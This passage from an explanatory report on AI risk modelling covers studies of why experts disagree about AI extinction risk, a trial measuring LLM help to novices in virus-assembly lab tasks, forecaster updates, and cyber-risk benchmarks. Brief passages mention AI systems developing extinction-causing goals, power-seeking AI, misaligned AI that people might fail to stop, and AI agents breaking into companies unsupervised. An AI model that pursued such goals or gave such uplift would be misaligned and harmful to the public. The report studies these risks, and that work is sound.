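Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. On the logarithmic scale, that premise explains almost none of the gap between their headline forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, so most of it must come from disagreement about what happens once such AI exists. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

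The groups also disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. A risk model that stops at 2100 would make much of this disagreement about timing look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

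The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the sceptics and the concerned group did not simply misunderstand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. It also found signs of deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of more intelligent species driving others extinct.

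But the institute had picked the 22 people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had helped find the concerned group. Other participants might have found better cruxes or changed their views more. *Risk Analysis* later published the study as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (Rosenberg, 2025).

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without involving the people who disagreed. They analyzed what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models separately broke each argument into premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. There were five types of premises: current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about cause and effect, and values.

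The AI models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for incompatible premises. They found conflicting conclusions in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. Current facts made up a much larger share of the premises, at 38.6%.

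For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The analysis traced their disagreement mainly to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. In a risk model, the first would be partly a speed parameter, and the second would be a structural assumption about whether the model includes a path from failure to recovery.

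Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration also pointed to causal beliefs and forecasts, more than moral conflict, as the source of disagreement. It is encouraging that two studies with such different methods agree, although the institute also found differences in outlook that a list of premises might not capture. If both studies are right, giving every team the same parameter values would not resolve much of the disagreement, because many of the differences are about how causes connect.

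The percentages count disagreements but don't measure how much each one affects the risk. One dispute over whether people could stop a misaligned AI system might matter more than a hundred others. Guests on one podcast are also a narrow sample. Many of the pairs had never spoken to each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some of the conflicts.

Speakers left some premises unstated, including 42.5% of those about values, so the AI models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the AI models reported the arguments faithfully, but the check didn't test whether they identified the right source of each disagreement.

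## Testing the models against new evidence

Evidence can settle some disagreements between AI risk models before a catastrophe happens. Nobody can show that a risk model is accurate without observing the outcomes it was built to prevent, so Jackson and colleagues suggest partial validation, which means checking one component of a model at a time.

A laboratory trial can test how often novices succeed in making a virus, which is one component of Righetti's formula for epidemics, but not how many people would try. Plots discovered by the police give some evidence about the number of attempts. His formula implies about 2.6 attempts a year without AI and 5.2 with it. If the police discover half of all attempts, they should find about four plots in three years if AI has no effect on motivation, and about eight if it doubles the number of attempts, as he assumes. Failed plots are precursors, smaller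 events on the path to a catastrophe. They are more common than catastrophes but still so rare that a count of six would be consistent with either view.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence so far on a component of the risk models comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 also had access to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

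The participants had an equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. They worked with a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

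Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but the AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Those steps aren't independent, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

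The same analysis directly estimates that AI multiplies success on the whole sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). A risk modeller who instead multiplied together the ratios of 1.4 for each of the three core tasks would get about 2.7, much higher than the direct estimate.

### What the trial means for Righetti's estimate

Righetti's AI scenario assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to STEM graduates' success rate in such a trial. In the real trial, the AI group's rate was 1.4 points lower. Applying the 1.32 ratio to everyone without a biology doctorate, and changing nothing else, raises the formula's annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.18%. Using the top of the range, 2.35, gives 0.22%, compared with 1.14% in his scenario. This suggests that the AI systems of mid-2025 didn't meet his condition. He never claimed that they did, so the result doesn't refute the formula.

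The group without AI provides a separate test of the baseline. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, whereas 6.6% of the trial's internet-only group succeeded in eight weeks. The trial was easier because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Active Site also says its virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. A higher success rate is therefore to be expected, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

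Suppose the 6.6% did apply to real attackers, and only 32% of them kept going for three months, as Righetti assumes. Laboratory success among STEM graduates would then be about 2%, twice his estimate. In the previous section's comparison, DNA screening becomes a better choice than vetting laboratory staff at roughly that rate. The result from the participants without AI may therefore be the more useful one for that decision.

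Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors. In a post for METR (2026), he argues that the trial helped establish a baseline for novices' ability, which had been a major point of disagreement.

### Two teams and one result

Another test is to update each risk model on the same evidence and compare how far the estimates move. Suppose a worried team thinks it 80% likely that the AI systems of mid-2025 tripled novices' chance of completing the core tasks, while a sceptical team thinks it 20% likely. For simplicity, the only alternative is that AI made no difference. Both teams put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.9% if AI tripled novices' chance of success and 0.3% if it didn't.

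Bayes' rule gives the new odds that AI triples success:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if AI triples success ÷ probability of the result if AI makes no difference)

The trial's counts are about seven times more likely if AI makes no difference than if it does, using the baseline success rate that best fits the counts in each case. Both teams should therefore divide their odds that AI makes a difference by about seven.

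| | Worried team | Sceptical team |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the trial | 4 | 0.25 |
| Odds after the trial | 0.57 | 0.036 |
| Chance that AI triples success | 80% → 36% | 20% → 3% |
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.78% → 0.52% | 0.42% → 0.32% |

Both teams changed their odds by the same factor, which is the fair way to compare their responses to the evidence, although the worried team's probability falls by 44 percentage points and the sceptical team's by only 17. They still disagree because one trial of this size can't outweigh such different starting points. If the dispute were about whether AI doubles success, the factor would be only about 2.6, and the worried team would still think a doubling 61% likely.

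If the worried team divided its odds by two instead of seven, it would be interpreting the trial differently, perhaps because it thought the participants hadn't learned to use AI well. This is a reasonable concern, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. But it is also an easy excuse after a disappointing result, so each team should write down beforehand how it would respond to each possible outcome.

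A risk model's structure also affects how much new evidence changes its estimate. A team that expects the police to stop nearly every novice might put the annual risk at 0.35% even if AI tripled laboratory success, so the trial would hardly change its estimate. Carlsmith's estimate wouldn't change at all, because it covers the risk from power-seeking AI.

### Forecasts before and after the trial

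The Forecasting Research Institute ran an exercise of this kind with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The three groups first predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

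The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists made the least accurate predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance.

Other evidence gives little reason to trust superforecasters over experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Overestimating the effect of AI also fits a wider pattern. Using results from 66 research projects, *Forecasting Social Science* found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, although their average forecast is still a good guide to which effects will be larger.

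The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

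The institute also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. The median outbreak forecast was then 0.7%, roughly double the original. In Righetti's formula, the annual risk also roughly doubles, from 0.16% to 0.33%, if laboratory success rises fivefold for everyone without a biology doctorate and nobody becomes more likely to try. The two approaches start from different levels of risk, but laboratory success has roughly the same proportional effect in both.

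The forecasts also converged after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The later range was much narrower. This convergence doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. The trial provided no evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic or how often a release would spread, and much of the original disagreement may have been about those questions. Showing half of the forecasters only the results would have revealed how much the forecasters were following each other.

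### An error in the opposite direction

Experts had instead underestimated AI progress on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, years before most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected.

Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass the test and, a few months later, overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory, perhaps because they expected test scores and practical help to rise together. A risk model that links test scores directly to an epidemic depends on the same assumption.

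The median expert in the survey put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After AI did so, the later group of 77 forecasters, who had not yet learned the trial's results, gave a median of only 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the later one used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but it suggests that people may react less to an actual test result than they expected to when it was hypothetical.

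Users don't seem to get the full benefit of an AI system's abilities. Scale Labs found that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biology tests. On the virology test, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest AI systems working alone. Part of the gap between novices with AI and AI alone may be due to newer AI.

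The disappointing laboratory results have two main explanations. If novices mostly lacked hands-on skill, better AI advice might not help them much, but if the advice was bad, newer AI systems could raise success rates quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analysed the participants' conversations with AI and found that it frequently gave incorrect advice, while AI systems from 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues also found that AI often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, the only one of the five tasks in which the AI group had a lower success rate.

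*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The forecasters expected much slower change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial with current AI systems would be a good test of both views.

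### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

Once an AI system can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, SaferAI's cyber risk models can't reflect any further improvement, even if a later system is ten times as fast or can attack a whole network without help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates a significantly higher total risk at that level than for the leading AI systems of late 2025, and AI has since come close to solving every task in Cybench.

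SaferAI's inputs are also weakest at the top of the scale, because the experts' estimates varied more as the tasks became harder. SaferAI's team thinks its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its current approach, and is working to add evidence from more realistic tests, transcripts and incident trackers.

Simulated networks are one promising source of new evidence. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. Even 26% is three times the 8.4% that Anterola and colleagues got by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. Records of where the failed attempts stopped would show which steps are hardest, and whether an AI system that completes one step is more likely to complete the next. A simulation can't show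 how many people would attack real companies or how much damage they would do.

Real incidents could help with those questions, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record what AI contributed, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Some incidents may not fit the existing risk models. Each of SaferAI's nine scenarios starts with a human attacker, as do the standard frameworks for describing cyber attacks. If AI agents break into a company without a human attacker directing them, SaferAI would need a tenth scenario, because changing the parameter values in the other nine could not represent such an attack.

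### Recording assumptions

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that tracking assumptions would be easier than validating a whole risk model. They recommend recording the assumptions in a register, which is more useful if it also lists in advance what should trigger a review. The table gives some possible entries for published risk models.

| Assumption | Used in | Trigger for a review | Has it happened? |
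|---|---|---|---|
| AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to complete the laboratory work | Righetti's AI scenario | Results from a laboratory trial | Yes, with no significant effect in mid-2025 |
| AI probably won't match top virologists on the written test before 2030 | The survey's 0.3% forecast | AI matches them | Yes, by April 2025 |
| The benchmarks can still register improvements in AI | SaferAI | AI solves nearly all the tasks | Yes, for Cybench |
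| Defences stay the same as AI improves | SaferAI | Defenders make wide use of AI | Someone would have to monitor this |

The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should prompt updates more than a fixed schedule should. Such evidence includes the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or an evaluation that contradicts an assumption. AI companies' usage logs could provide early warning, but outside modellers may not have access to them.

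A regular schedule is still useful for collecting the evidence. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, because they take too long to run between when an AI model is finished and when it is released. Developers released four leading AI models while his own trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, and took a team of four over a year. He accepts that waiting for the next trial makes sense only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards after release, which it can't do reliably once people have downloaded the AI model's weights.

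Modellers should also compare a new result with their old estimate before using the result to change the risk model. If a team resets the model's laboratory success rate to match a trial, the model's agreement with that trial is no longer evidence that the model works.

### The objection of false precision

Checking a model's components does not validate its final estimate, and critics object that expressing that estimate as a number creates an illusion of knowledge. Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion a year depends on multipliers they chose by judgement, although it looks exact. Some workshop participants worried that extra detail gives "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. If ten parameters are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine if the errors are independent, and about a thousand if they all point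 the same way.

Critics add that experts can agree on every parameter and still reject the total, for instance if the formula leaves out criminals who take up an attack once it becomes profitable.

Modellers reply that the alternatives hide uncertainty too. AI companies' safety policies use phrases like "meaningful uplift", which two people can interpret very differently without noticing. Jackson and colleagues say the aim is to give decision makers enough information to act reasonably under uncertainty, without claiming to predict the future perfectly.

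SaferAI points to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the huge ones regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with minor failures. This is a good argument for using risk models to find weak points, but a less persuasive one for trusting their total risk estimates, especially as nuclear engineers had records of how often many components failed.

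Both sides could accept less exact reporting. Workshop participants favoured combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. By that standard, Anterola and colleagues would report their estimate as "tens of billions of dollars a year", and Righetti would report the AI-assisted risk as "between about 0.1% and 10% a year".
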